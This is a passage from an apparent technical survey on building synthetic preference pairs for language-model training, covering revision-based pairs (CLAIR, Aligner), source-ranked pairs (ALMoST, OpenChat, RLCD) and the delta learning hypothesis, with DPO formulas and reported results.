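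Bai and colleagues also scored the revisions with reward models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. If they had paired each revision with its original and ranked the revision higher, the ranking would have been right for harmlessness but, on average, wrong for helpfulness.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. Skipping the critique made small models' revisions worse but made little difference with large models. A plausible written reason for a change is therefore weak evidence that the change is good.

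### Turning the original and its revision into a pair

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to revise answers. They collected answers from eight open models to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then corrected the answers according to written principles, leaving good ones unchanged. Ji and colleagues used SFT to train the model to produce the corrected answer from the question and original answer. They first trained it just to copy answers, which improved the final result.

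They mainly wanted to build a corrector that could revise a finished model's answers as it produced them. The corrector can be much weaker than the model it corrects. A 2-billion-parameter version raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0 to 58.3 per cent.

Ji and colleagues also used the corrector to make preference pairs. The student answers a question and the corrector revises the answer. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on such pairs for three rounds, and its answers became safer and more helpful. Three rounds of ordinary preference training also made the student more helpful but left its answers unsafe. The correctors had learned from the same preference datasets that the ordinary rounds used, so the difference probably lies in how the pairs were built. In each new round, the rejected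 responses came from the latest version of the student, which kept the data close to what it would write.

*MetaAligner* (2024) describes a corrector that learns from existing preference pairs. It is trained to turn the weaker response into the stronger one, given a prompt that names the qualities to improve. Because different models may have written the two responses independently, the corrector could learn to replace answers more than to edit them. The corrector in *Stream Aligner* (2025) works one sentence at a time, copying a sentence that is already good and rewriting one that is not. The two versions in each pair are identical up to that sentence.

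In *IterAlign*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) collected a model's bad answers to adversarial prompts and had GPT-4 write new principles to cover the faults. The model revised its answers under those principles and then trained on the revisions by SFT, much as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. The original answers were not used in training, so Cao and colleagues are mistaken in listing IterAlign among the methods that create preference data by refinement.

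*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest recipe for refinement-based pairs, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The student model writes a response, and a stronger model revises it as lightly as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

They used GPT-4-turbo to revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They told GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher correcting a student's work. It had to reason about what to improve, make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy every part that needed no correction. It also had to not hint that the result was a revision. After dropping revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, they had about 29,000 pairs.

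In the published example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. The student's answer counts two Paris restaurants in one line and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo corrects the first count to three and keeps the outline of the answer. It also drops the student's closing question and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even this illustrative pair differs in ways that have little to do with the error.

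Two other methods on Cao and colleagues' list are borderline cases. In *Safer-Instruct* (2023), a model writes the instruction that an existing text would answer, and a filter removes instructions of the wrong kind. According to Cao and colleagues, the finished data combine raw text with responses from GPT-4. The method therefore seems closer to source-based construction, with GPT-4's response ranked above the raw text because of its origin.

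The other borderline case is UltraInteract, which pairs correct reasoning with incorrect reasoning. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) reports 220,000 pairs of complete multi-turn attempts and 240,000 pairs of single steps. When a problem's answer can be checked, correctness is a firmer basis for ranking the two responses than assuming that a revision is an improvement.

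### How much text the two responses share

Revision is useful because the two responses should differ mainly where the reviser improved something. Two independent answers to the same prompt may also differ in tone, length, layout and choice of examples, and DPO does not separate the differences that matter from those that don't.

Shared text helps because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If the chosen response $c$ and the rejected response $r$ have the same first $k$ tokens, those tokens contribute equally to $g_c$ and $g_r$ and cancel in the margin:

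$$g_c - g_r = \sum_{t>k} \log \frac{p(c_t \mid c_{<t})}{q(c_t \mid c_{<t})} - \sum_{t>k} \log \frac{p(r_t \mid r_{<t})}{q(r_t \mid r_{<t})}$$

Here $c_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $c_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the prompt. If two answers both begin "A soft-boiled egg takes about" and then give different times, the opening has no effect on the loss. The terms for matching words after the first difference cancel only approximately, because the text before those words differs.

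D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used Jaccard similarity and edit distance to measure how similar the two responses were in CLAIR pairs and in three other kinds of pair built from the same prompts. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

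| How the pair was made | Jaccard similarity (%) | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: GPT-4-turbo revises the student's answer | 43.1 | 1,108 |
| A judge picks between two answers from the student | 39.1 | 1,258 |
| A judge picks between answers from other models | 18.1 | 1,203 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer against the student's | 24.4 | 1,607 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that CLAIR has the best contrasts by a wide margin. The margin is wide against pairs from different models, but two answers sampled from the student are almost as similar as an answer and its revision. The Jaccard similarity is 43.1 for an answer and its revision and 39.1 for two student answers. If both responses in a pair use the same number of distinct tokens, they share about 60 per cent of them in the first case and 56 per cent in the second. Jaccard similarity ignores word order and counts common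 words such as "the", so it may understate CLAIR's advantage. On edit distance, CLAIR's lead is 12 per cent.

The revisions are not very light either. An edit distance of 1,108 characters amounts to nearly 200 words.

The last row of the table is a better test of the instruction to revise, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response in both cases. When it answered from scratch, the similarity was only 24.4 per cent. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained their best student on CLAIR pairs with a new objective called APO.

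### Revisions that are no better

The basic recipe ranks each revision above the original without testing whether it is better. CLAIR's filters check only format and length, so a revision that introduces a factual error still passes if it is well formatted and close to the original in length.

Even a trained corrector sometimes makes answers worse. Ji and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter corrector improved most models' average results on most tests, but on one set of harmful questions it reduced the average helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat's answers by 6.6 per cent.

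To filter out failed revisions, a developer can have a judge model compare each revision with the original, preferably in both orders, and keep the pair only if the revision wins. Suppose 80 of 100 revisions are real improvements and the judge is right 90 per cent of the time. It keeps 72 good pairs and 2 bad ones, so the share of bad pairs falls from 20 per cent to under 3. But a judge from the same model family as the reviser may well miss the same errors. If it still keeps the 72 good pairs but lets through half of the 20 failures, 10 of the 82 remaining pairs are bad, or about 12 per cent.

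IterAlign had a weaker check, in which GPT-3.5-turbo rated each revision as positive or negative without comparing it with the original. Every revision passed, which Chen, Wen and their co-workers attribute to the models' ability to follow principles in a prompt. Because the check rejected nothing, it's hard to know whether it would have caught a bad revision.

Rules that a program can verify are more reliable where they apply. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used prompts with explicit requirements, such as a set number of bullet points or a required keyword, and accepted a correction only if it met every requirement. From 2,428 answers that had met at least half but not all of their requirements, they obtained 1,443 such corrections. The other 41 per cent yielded no usable pair, which suggests that a method without this check might let in a similar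 share of doubtful pairs.

When an open question has a known answer, the judge can use that answer to score responses. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *DT2IT-MRM* to build preference data for models that judge answers about images. GPT-5.2 scored the candidates once as a list and once individually, with access to the reference answer, and the team kept only the pairs whose order was the same both times. The candidates were mostly samples rather than revisions, but the same check would work for revised answers.

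### When both responses become less probable

DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen response less probable, because the loss depends only on how much the chosen response's log-probability changes relative to the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.241 if the chosen response loses 5 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 18. The loss is the same if the chosen response gains 5 and the rejected one loses 8. The chosen response becomes about 148 times less probable in the first case and about 148 times more probable in the second.

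Revision pairs are especially prone to this problem. Suppose the two responses differ in a single token, and the student already gives the better token a probability of one half. That token's log-probability can rise by at most 0.69, while the worse token's can fall without limit, so most of the margin must come from making the rejected response less likely. Where the same words follow the edit in both responses, their contexts are nearly identical, so lowering their probability in one response tends to lower it in the other.

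In the 2024 paper that introduced DPO-Positive, Pal and colleagues found this failure especially in datasets whose paired responses differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues named it likelihood displacement and traced it to pairs in which the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar. In some of their experiments, the lost probability went to responses with the opposite meaning.

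Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a student on corrections paired with its own failed answers. The reward for rejected responses had fallen to −8.83 after 60 training steps, and by step 100 the reward for chosen responses was negative too. Rewards in DPO are changes in log-probability multiplied by $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a reward of −8.83 is a fall of about 88 in log-probability, far more than in the worked example.

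DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less probable than under the reference model:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_c - g_r - \lambda \max(0, -g_c))\big)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the case where the chosen response loses 5 has a margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.371. The case where it gains 5 still has a loss of 0.241, so training now favors that case.

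Another remedy is to add an ordinary imitation term for the chosen response to the DPO loss. UltraInteract's developers made a related change to their reward model, adding a term that directly raises the rewards of correct steps and lowers those of incorrect ones. They had found that the absolute size of rewards mattered for reasoning, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not constrain it.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is sometimes harmless. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that a student model whose answers usually score 9 out of 10 would not improve by imitating a chosen response that scores 8. But in refinement-based pairs, the chosen response is supposed to be better than the one the student just wrote, so making it less likely usually defeats the purpose of training on the pair.

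### Learning the marks of editing

If a reviser has worked on every chosen response and no rejected one, a model trained on the pairs can use any trace of the reviser's work, such as a favourite phrase, a more engaging tone or extra length, as a shortcut for telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues criticize datasets in which a model creates the rejected response by inserting errors into a good one. They say that reward models trained on such pairs generalize poorly because they learn the regular differences between edited and original text. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves. In CLAIR the edited response is the chosen one, but a model trained on its pairs could still learn to distinguish edited text from original text.

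In CLAIR pairs, every chosen response also comes from another model and every rejected one from the student, the arrangement that did worst in He and colleagues' experiments on mixing sources. The revisions keep much of the student's text, which should weaken the signal from style, though nobody has measured by how much. GPT-4-turbo was also instructed not to mention any correction, but this removes only the most obvious trace of the revision.

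Having the student write its own corrections reduces the difference in style between the two answers in a pair. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe what was wrong with an answer, then had the student rewrite it with that hint. Even so, training on these pairs lengthened the student's answers on one instruction-following benchmark from an average of 1,584 tokens to 5,920. They suspect that the student had learned to cover more of a prompt's requirements by writing more, which looks like a shortcut. This happened even though the pairs contained no prose from a second model.

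When all the answers to a question about an image scored highly, Zhang and colleagues produced a worse one by adding noise to the image and having the same model answer again, rather than by editing an existing answer. The new answer was worse because the noise obscured details in the image, but its style probably stayed much the same. A text-only version of this method might hide a part of the document that the question depends on.

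### Pairs from an agent's shortened runs

An agent is a language model that works in many steps, often calling tools such as web search. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, refined whole agent runs by removing wasted steps. In one run, the agent searches for the founder of SAGE Publishing, then searches for information about its London office and gets the same snippet. No later step uses the second result, so the refined run omits the second search.

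To find such steps, GPT-5.4 marked which rounds of a run supplied facts to later ones, and a fixed procedure then deleted rounds that nothing depended on ("leaf pruning"). Two other versions also merged parallel rounds. The strict version required them to draw on the same earlier rounds and feed the same later ones, while the relaxed version required only the first condition. As a baseline, called Critical-Path, Chen and colleagues had a model simply mark rounds as redundant, with a check that stopped it from deleting the source of a name in the final answer.

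Each refined run became the chosen response, and the raw run became the rejected one. Both ended in the same answer, so the pairs mainly taught the student to work efficiently. In most preference data, a student that just learned to be shorter would be learning a shortcut, but here that was close to the goal.

The student was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, trained by SFT on the raw runs. The table shows the results of training that model further with DPO, averaged over four sets of questions about images.

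| Pairs used for DPO | Number of pairs | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 48.4 | 20,900 |
| Leaf pruning | 986 | 47.2 | 4,800 |
| Strict merging | 1,175 | 48.9 | 4,500 |
| Relaxed merging | 1,322 | 47.2 | 4,700 |
| Critical-Path | 4,446 | Diverged | Diverged |

Training on the first three kinds of pair cut the student's token use by more than three quarters with little change in average accuracy, though accuracy on a set that requires multimodal search fell by 5 to 10 points. After SFT on the leaf-pruned runs alone, the student had higher accuracy, 50.0 per cent, but used about 14,700 tokens per question.

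Training on the Critical-Path pairs diverged, and the model's output overflowed its context window, even though the loss included an imitation term to keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling. Chen and colleagues explain that these pairs pushed the student too far from familiar runs. When DPO started from a model already trained by SFT on Critical-Path runs, the same pairs did not cause divergence. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points and token use fell to about 5,000.

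The chosen runs were also poor. SFT on them gave 44.3 per cent accuracy, against 48.4 per cent for the raw runs, because the deletions sometimes removed facts that later rounds still cited. The check on names in the final answer was too narrow to prevent this. It is therefore unclear how much of the divergence came from bad revisions rather than from the distance between student and data.

### Changing the prompt to fit a failed response

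Wang and colleagues' method, Bidirectional Preference Synthesis, makes use of the fact that a failed response may be a good answer to a slightly different prompt. If a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points and the student model writes a good answer with three, the usual preference pair ranks a corrected two-point answer above the student's. Wang and colleagues add a second pair, in which the prompt asks for three points and the same two responses are ranked in the opposite order.

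This method excludes factual errors, unsafe content and incomplete answers, because a false statement, for example, isn't the right answer to any honest prompt. Gemini wrote each new prompt to describe what the failed response had achieved, and a separate judging step then rejected unclear cases, leaving 282 of 316 candidates. When people compared the responses under 200 such prompts from a separate test set, their majority vote agreed with the reversed order 99 per cent of the time.

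Ordinary correction data can teach a model to disfavour the "failed" responses even where they are correct. Wang and colleagues trained one student on the 1,443 ordinary pairs and another on those pairs plus the 282 reversed ones. They then tested both under new prompts that the "failed" responses fitted better. The first student's DPO rewards favoured the right response only 6.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for the second, which still ranked every pair correctly under the original prompts. The second student's average margin under the new prompts was barely above zero, so it had mostly unlearned the wrong preference without acquiring a strong one in its place.

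Adding 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs left the figure at 6.8 per cent, so extra training data alone can't explain the change. Adding reversed pairs whose prompts were made by mechanically altering the violated requirements raised it to 32.9 per cent. The prompt evidently has to match what the response does.

The reversed pairs also weaken two of the shortcuts. The edited response is now the chosen one in 84 per cent of the pairs rather than all of them. With the reversed pairs included, answers averaged 2,565 tokens on the benchmark where they had previously averaged 5,920, and the chosen responses' rewards stayed positive throughout training.

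The clearest practical gain was in conversations with several turns. On a multilingual test of instruction-following, the untrained student scored 69.5 per cent on the third turn. Training on ordinary pairs lowered this to 66.1, while adding the reversed pairs raised it to 70.5. But when the number of reversed pairs rose from about 20 to 30 per cent of the number of ordinary pairs, the average on another instruction-following benchmark fell from 35.5 to 32.8, below the untrained student's 33.6.

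## Ranking responses by the model or prompt that produced them

Revision needs a capable model to read each response and find something to improve. Ranking by source skips that step because the developer decides beforehand that one source, such as a large model, is better than another, such as a small model.

Ranking responses by source assumes that one source is better than another on average. A large model beats a small one on most prompts but not all, so some pairs will be ranked the wrong way round. The sources also differ in ways unrelated to quality, and a student model trained on the pairs learns those differences too. Even so, the method works better than these two faults suggest.

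### Five ranked sources in ALMoST

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) wanted to train an assistant with few human labels and without using a proprietary model such as ChatGPT. Their method, ALMoST, starts from Meta's pretrained LLaMA models, which had no training as assistants. To get usable answers, they put example conversations in the prompt for the models to imitate. They then assumed that a response is better if it comes from a larger model or from a prompt with more or better examples.

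Researchers collected five responses to each of 10,000 machine-written queries and ranked them by source. They later checked the ranking by having GPT-4 compare each source's answers to 80 questions with those of Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant, presenting each pair of answers in both orders.

| Assumed rank | Model size | Examples in the prompt | Wins, ties and losses against Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
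| 1 | 30 billion | 3, longer and more careful | 77, 13, 70 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5, standard | 39, 21, 100 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3, standard | 17, 17, 126 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3, standard | 12, 14, 134 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1, standard | 12, 15, 133 |

The top two sources clearly differ from each other and from the rest. The bottom two are indistinguishable on this test, so the order of a pair of responses drawn from them may be little better than random. The prompt mattered more than the size of the model. With the careful examples, the 7-billion-parameter model won 52 comparisons, more than the 30-billion-parameter model won with the standard examples, so ranking by size alone would have reversed their order.

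Kim and colleagues write that their assumptions "are often wrong" because a model's samples vary, and that the resulting noise made reward-model training unstable. They therefore added two filters. The first removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know". To exclude pairs whose chosen response was suspiciously short, it also required that response to be longer than the rejected one or longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ is the average length of the responses to that query and $S$ is their standard deviation. The second filter kept a pair only if another reward model, trained on answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, agreed with the order. Because that reward model acts as a judge, the final ALMoST data is ranked by source but also filtered by a judge.

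Much of the reward model's accuracy depended on the filters. Trained on the 13,687 filtered pairs, it matched human preferences 65.2 per cent of the time on a test of helpfulness, the same as a model trained on 11,738 human-labelled pairs. Accuracy was 63.3 per cent without the judge's veto and 55.5 per cent without the filter for phrases and length, which is worse than always picking the longer response (59.4 per cent).

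### Weighting examples in OpenChat

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, used source labels without building any pairs. They had about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, roughly 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with GPT-3.5. The two models had answered different prompts, so there was nothing to pair. Instead, each conversation received a reward that depended only on its source $c$:

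$$r_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \text{ is GPT-4} \\ \alpha & \text{if } c \text{ is GPT-3.5, with } \alpha < 1 \end{cases}$$

The speaker labels in each conversation also identify its source, with one set for GPT-4 conversations and another for GPT-3.5 conversations. After training, the student always receives the GPT-4 label.

The training objective comes from the same goal as DPO, high reward with a penalty for drift, but the student is held close to the source's own responses rather than to a copy of itself. If $p_c(y)$ is the probability that source $c$ gives response $y$, the best student is

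$$p^*(y \mid c) \propto p_c(y)\, e^{r_c/\beta}$$

and training the student towards it means maximizing the average of

$$e^{r_c/\beta} \log p(y \mid c)$$

over the data. This is SFT with a weight on each example. Wang and colleagues set the weights directly, to 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. Since there are about ten times as many GPT-3.5 conversations, the two sources have nearly the same total weight.

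In this formula, every response from a given source has the same reward, so the factor $e^{r_c/\beta}$ cancels when the probabilities for that source are made to add up to one, leaving $p^*(y \mid c) = p_c(y)$. Whatever the rewards are, the ideal student imitates GPT-4 after the GPT-4 label and GPT-3.5 after the GPT-3.5 label. The weights matter only because a real student has to imitate both sources with one limited set of parameters.

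The results fit this reading. The table gives win rates for a 13-billion-parameter student, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Training | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Source labels and weights | 77.3 |
| Source labels only | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 60.5 |
| Plain SFT on all conversations | 52.7 |
| Plain SFT on GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5 |

The labels account for most of the gain over plain SFT. Weighting without labels did worse than discarding the GPT-3.5 conversations. Wang and colleagues concede that their assumption about quality "may be overly simplistic", since it gives a poor GPT-4 answer ten times the weight of an excellent GPT-3.5 answer.

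### Agreement between rankings in CycleAlign

Cao and colleagues correctly class ALMoST and OpenChat as source-based, but they also include CycleAlign, which relies mainly on a judge.

In *CycleAlign* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter student wrote several responses to a prompt. ChatGPT ranked them and also wrote a better response. The student then trained on ChatGPT's ranking, with a supervised fine-tuning term for the best response. The student's own probabilities provided a second ranking of the same responses.

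Hong and colleagues compare the two rankings only to improve ChatGPT's judging. If ChatGPT's order is A, B, C and the student's is B, A, C, the longest orders they share are "A, C" and "B, C". The researchers keep "A, C", because ChatGPT ranked A above B, and add it to ChatGPT's prompt as an example for the next round. The cycle repeats until the two models agree completely, up to five times per prompt.

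The order that the student learns from therefore never depends on agreement. The only assumption Hong and colleagues make about sources is that ChatGPT's own response is better than the student's, which they don't check. On human-preference prompts, a LLaMA student trained this way scored 68.4 with a separate reward model, compared with 67.4 for training with the same ranking loss on human-labelled data.

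### Two prompts to one model

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used the same pretrained LLaMA model to write both responses in each pair. They added a short description of the reply to come to each prompt, calling for a harmless reply in one version and a harmful reply in the other. They labeled the reply to the first version as the chosen response. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter student by reinforcement learning.

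In one example, a user wants to make an abusive claim about someone. Two ordinary samples from the model both helped with the wording, so a judge had no useful basis for choosing between them. With the contrasting prompts, one reply warned of serious consequences for the person's life, and the other told the user to go ahead because the internet never forgets.

The two prompts should be as similar as possible except for the word meant to make the replies differ. If the "good" prompt were also longer or more formal, the replies would differ in length or formality as well, and the student would learn that difference. Yang and colleagues found that matching the wording was often more worthwhile than strengthening the contrast.

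They also compared prompt-based labels with labels from a judge. They had the LLaMA model that wrote the replies choose the better one in each of the same pairs, then trained a second student on its choices. They used GPT-4 to compare the two students.

| Task | Prompt-based labels win, 7B model wrote the pairs (%) | Prompt-based labels win, 30B model wrote the pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0 | 54.6 |
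| Helpfulness | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Story outlines | 88.8 | 36.4 |

The small model was much better at writing a good or bad reply on request than at telling the two apart afterwards. At 30 billion parameters, judging worked about as well as contrasting prompts overall, and clearly better for story outlines. Today's judge models are far stronger than a pretrained 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, so contrasting prompts have probably lost this advantage wherever good answers are easy to recognize.

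Prompt-based labels were noisy even where they gave better results. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs, the reward model trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's pairs matched the human labels 64.4 per cent of the time for helpfulness but only 52.4 per cent for harmlessness, barely better than chance. The corresponding reward model trained on judged pairs did worse on harmlessness, at 35.6 per cent.

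*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the reply to the good prompt is not guaranteed to be better, because a model may misunderstand its instruction and sampling is random. It therefore has the model score both replies, again with a pair of contrasting prompts. This brings back a judge, as the second filter does in ALMoST.

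### Ordering models by their benchmark scores

Size is a crude guide to quality when the models come from different developers. Jung, Park and Jung (2025), in *Like Father, Like Son*, instead ordered the models behind UltraFeedback by their benchmark results. Their method is called KARMA in this paper and also goes by the name ZEBRA. They rescaled each benchmark so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged:

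$$S(M) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{b_j(M) - \min_j}{\max_j - \min_j}$$

Here $b_j(M)$ is model $M$'s score on benchmark $j$, $\min_j$ and $\max_j$ are the lowest and highest scores any model gets on that benchmark, and $m$ is the number of benchmarks. In every pair, the chosen response is the one from the model with the higher $S$.

Jung and colleagues argue that the two models should be close in ability, because a very wide gap teaches the student only trivial differences. Their overall results give this little support. Pairing the two models with the highest averages gave students a mean score of 0.31, the same as with UltraFeedback's judged order, while pairing the two with the most similar benchmark profiles gave 0.29. Similarity did help the larger students (7 to 8 billion parameters). Matching UltraFeedback's result is encouraging for a method that ranks responses without reading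 them, although several of the benchmarks used to rank the teachers were also used to test the students.

### The delta learning hypothesis

All these methods start from a source that the developer believes to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether the better source has to be good. They hypothesized that some preference pairs can train a student beyond the quality of the chosen response, even when that response is no better than what the student can already write, so that SFT on it does not help and may do harm. The student learns from the quality gap between the two responses, which is the "delta" of the title. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a pair that fails to help does not refute it.

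Geng and colleagues first noticed the effect in UltraFeedback. They removed all responses from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and trained newer Llama models on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

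Geng and colleagues then built an artificial case in which "quality" was the number of bold headers in a response, so they could measure it exactly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headers on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. They trained the model on responses with fixed numbers of headers.

| Training | Headers in the training responses | Headers written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
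| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headers made it write fewer headers than before, as one would expect. Training it to prefer responses with three headers over those with two made it write 81. No training response had more than three, so the model had learned to write more headers and went far beyond its examples. The controls rule out a general effect of DPO, because reversing the pairs lowered the number of headers and using pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged.

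The result also shows the risk of shortcuts. In the published example, the trained model put nearly every word in bold, which made the text absurd.

Geng and colleagues next tested actual response quality by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Because the chosen answers were its own, none was better than its usual output. The model's average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is small, but most of the individual benchmarks also improved.

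### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The main experiment started from the version of Tülu 3 that had been through SFT but not preference training. Tülu 3's original preference pairs use responses from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, scored by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses, without using a judge. One small model wrote all the chosen responses, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones.

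| Pairs used for DPO | Chosen source's own average | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched the original data. Their lead of 0.4 is slight, and Geng and colleagues chose the best of five random seeds for their final setup, as the Tülu 3 team had also done, so the result doesn't establish that small models are better teachers. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the original data higher, at an average of 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for those in the small-model pairs.

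Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the student on average, but it is not a "weak" teacher in mathematics. It scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the student began at 31.2 and ended at 42.6. Instruction-following is a clearer example of a student improving with a weaker teacher. On IFEval, a test of whether responses obey checkable instructions, the Qwen model scores 64.0, and the student went from 71.3 to 78.6. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved the student overall, although its average score was 11.4 points below the student's.

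The result also holds with another student and another loss. Training on the same Qwen pairs with SimPO raised the average to 62.4. When Geng and colleagues built such pairs for OLMo 2, another open model, its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data. In the later pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred response also comes from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model.

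### How wide the gap should be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 21 possible pairs of models. Geng and colleagues trained a student model on responses from each pair. To measure the quality gap within a pair, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, then compared the averages. The students' results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55, then levelled off. Tülu 3's original response pairs fell on the same curve, although a judge had ranked the responses in them.

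He et al. found that very wide margins were harmful, whereas this curve stays flat. The two results are compatible because He et al. selected individual pairs by margin, while pairs with an average gap of 0.55 still have a wide range of margins.

Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, their absolute quality mattered less than the gap between them and the rejected responses, and better ones added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model produced larger gains than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. He and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from high-scoring chosen responses. Their low-scoring chosen responses may have been worse than the student's own, and Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains in that case.

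Two of the 21 combinations, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. Geng and colleagues observed that both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training, an effect called likelihood displacement that also occurs with revision pairs. They suggest this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's, because training then pushes the student away from good behaviour.

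That can't be the whole explanation, since pairing the same 72B responses with those of a much smaller model did no harm. A narrow gap also makes more labels wrong. Suppose the difference in quality between two responses follows a bell curve across prompts. If the better source wins 80 per cent of the time, halving the average gap lowers that to about 66 per cent. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these wrong labels from that of the falling probabilities.

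### Why two weak sources can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a vector $x$ of $d$ random numbers. A model is a vector $\theta$, and it outputs 1 if $\theta \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. An ideal vector $\theta^*$ determines the correct outputs.

A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. At 0 degrees every answer is right, and at 90 degrees the model does no better than chance. An accuracy of 80 per cent means an angle of 36 degrees, 70 per cent means 54 degrees and 60 per cent means 72 degrees.

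Now take a student and two teachers, all imperfect. For each input, the better teacher's answer $y_c$ is the chosen one and the worse teacher's answer $y_r$ is the rejected one. Training on one pair moves the student by a small multiple of

$$(y_c - y_r)\, x$$

If the teachers agree, this is zero and nothing happens, even if both are wrong. The student moves only when they disagree. Averaged over all inputs, the movement is proportional to

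$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' vectors, scaled to length 1. Each teacher's vector has a part that points along $\theta^*$ and a part that points sideways, which represents its errors. The better teacher has more of the useful part, so after subtraction some of it is always left over. This is true however bad both teachers are.

The sideways parts may not cancel, and they can hurt if they happen to point the same way as the student's own errors. The theorem's condition weighs one against the other:

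$$(a_c - a_r)(1 - a_0^2) - a_0\,(s \cdot w) > 0$$

Here $a_c$, $a_r$ and $a_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with $\theta^*$. The vectors $s$ and $w$ are the components perpendicular to $\theta^*$ of the student (also scaled to length 1) and of $v$. The first term is the useful signal, and the second measures how much the teachers' leftover errors reinforce the student's. If the condition holds and there are enough dimensions, a suitable amount of training improves the student with high probability.

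The condition usually holds when $d$ is large, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so $s \cdot w$ is close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs improve the student. The useful term there is about 0.096, while the other term is typically around 0.013.

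In this case, the gain is tiny if the teachers' errors are unrelated, and the student reaches only about 80.2 per cent accuracy at the best stopping point. With unlimited training, the student would point along $v$ itself and its accuracy would fall to about 57 per cent, so the theorem specifies how long to train.

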